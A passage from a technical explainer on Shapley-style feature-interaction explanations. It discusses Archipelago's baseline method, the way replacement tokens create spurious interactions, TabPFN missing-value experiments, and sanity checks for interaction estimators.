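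*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) uses a neutral baseline, which for text replaces each removed word with an underscore. Its method, Archipelago, calculates the discrete derivative of each pair twice, once with all other words removed and once with all of them present. It then averages the squares of the two results, so that opposite signs don't cancel. In the majority vote among three bits discussed earlier, the interaction of a pair is 1 when the third bit is absent and −1 when it is present. The Shapley interaction index averages these to zero, but Archipelago gives the pair a strength of 1.

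To explain a group of words, Archipelago reports the group's total effect, $v(S)-v(\emptyset)$, rather than its Möbius coefficient. Tsang and colleagues argue that this is easier to interpret. In one example, the pair "bad" and "awful" has a positive interaction under the Shapley-Taylor index, even though both words are negative. This can happen when the words' effects overlap. If each word alone lowers the score by 0.6 and both together lower it by 0.9, the interaction is $-0.9+0.6+0.6=+0.3$. The total effect is $-0.9$ because it also includes the main effects of both words.

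The method assumes that the underscore doesn't interact with the remaining words. If the underscore itself affects the model's score, false interactions can appear. Suppose a model is additive in two words, but its score also changes by $c$ whenever the text contains an underscore. This adds $c$ to $v(\emptyset)$, $v(1)$ and $v(2)$ but not to $v(12)$, which creates an interaction of $-c$. If the change is instead $c$ times the square of the number of underscores, every pair of words gets the same additional interaction of $2c$. Similar values for many unrelated pairs are therefore a reason to suspect that the underscore is affecting the score.

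Olsen and Christensen's experiments show how large the effect of an unfamiliar replacement can be, although they used tables rather than text or images. In one version, they gave TabPFN complete rows as examples and then marked the removed features as missing. In another, the examples had the same pattern of missing values as the inputs. The scores below are for version 2.5 of TabPFN, trained only on synthetic data, and use the same measure as the earlier table:

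| Examples given to TabPFN | Abalone, 7 features | Diabetes | Red wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete rows | 6.501 | 0.449 | 0.245 |
| Rows with missing values, one model for all sets | 1.191 | 0.156 | 0.150 |
| Rows with missing values, one model per set size | 1.163 | 0.155 | 0.148 |

With complete examples, the estimates for diabetes and wine were further from the conditional average than those from plain row substitution. Olsen and Christensen suspect that TabPFN's original training included too few tables with whole columns missing. These results measure errors in $v(S)$, not in interactions, but they suggest that a marker for missing data isn't necessarily neutral even when a model accepts it. This is a reason to compare several replacements in language models before interpreting an interaction.

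### Checks a reader can run

Readers can first check whether the explanation names its reference distribution. Sarpong and Commey treat the value function and the reference as separate choices, and the explanation needs to state both. "Interventional" doesn't identify which background rows the software used, and "conditional" doesn't identify the estimator. A complete description also gives the number of rows and states whether the software used the same rows for every feature set. For text and images, it specifies what replaces the removed features.

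One can then repeat the calculation with the other average. If an interaction changes sign, as it does for the AND gate, its interpretation depends on how the explanation handles correlation. Repeating the calculation with a new background sample or another conditional estimator shows how much of the difference could be estimation error. The comparison should cover the interactions as well as the Shapley values.

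A final check is to run the same software on a model known to be additive. Under the interventional average with shared rows, all interactions should be zero apart from rounding. Under the conditional average, correlated features can produce genuine interactions, so a nonzero result doesn't by itself indicate an error. Shuffling each column of the data separately removes the dependence between features, and after refitting the estimator to the shuffled data, the interactions should be close to zero here too. The linear regression in the example of $x_1^2$ would fail this test.

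The shuffled test doesn't show whether an estimator handles correlation correctly. For that, one can simulate Gaussian features and compare the estimate with the formula that Fumagalli and colleagues derived for linear models. The expected pairwise interactions are:

| Test model and data | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model, original data | 0 | Usually nonzero if features are correlated |
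| Additive model, columns shuffled separately | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1+x_2$ at $(1,1)$, standard Gaussian features with correlation 0.8 | 0 | −1.6 |
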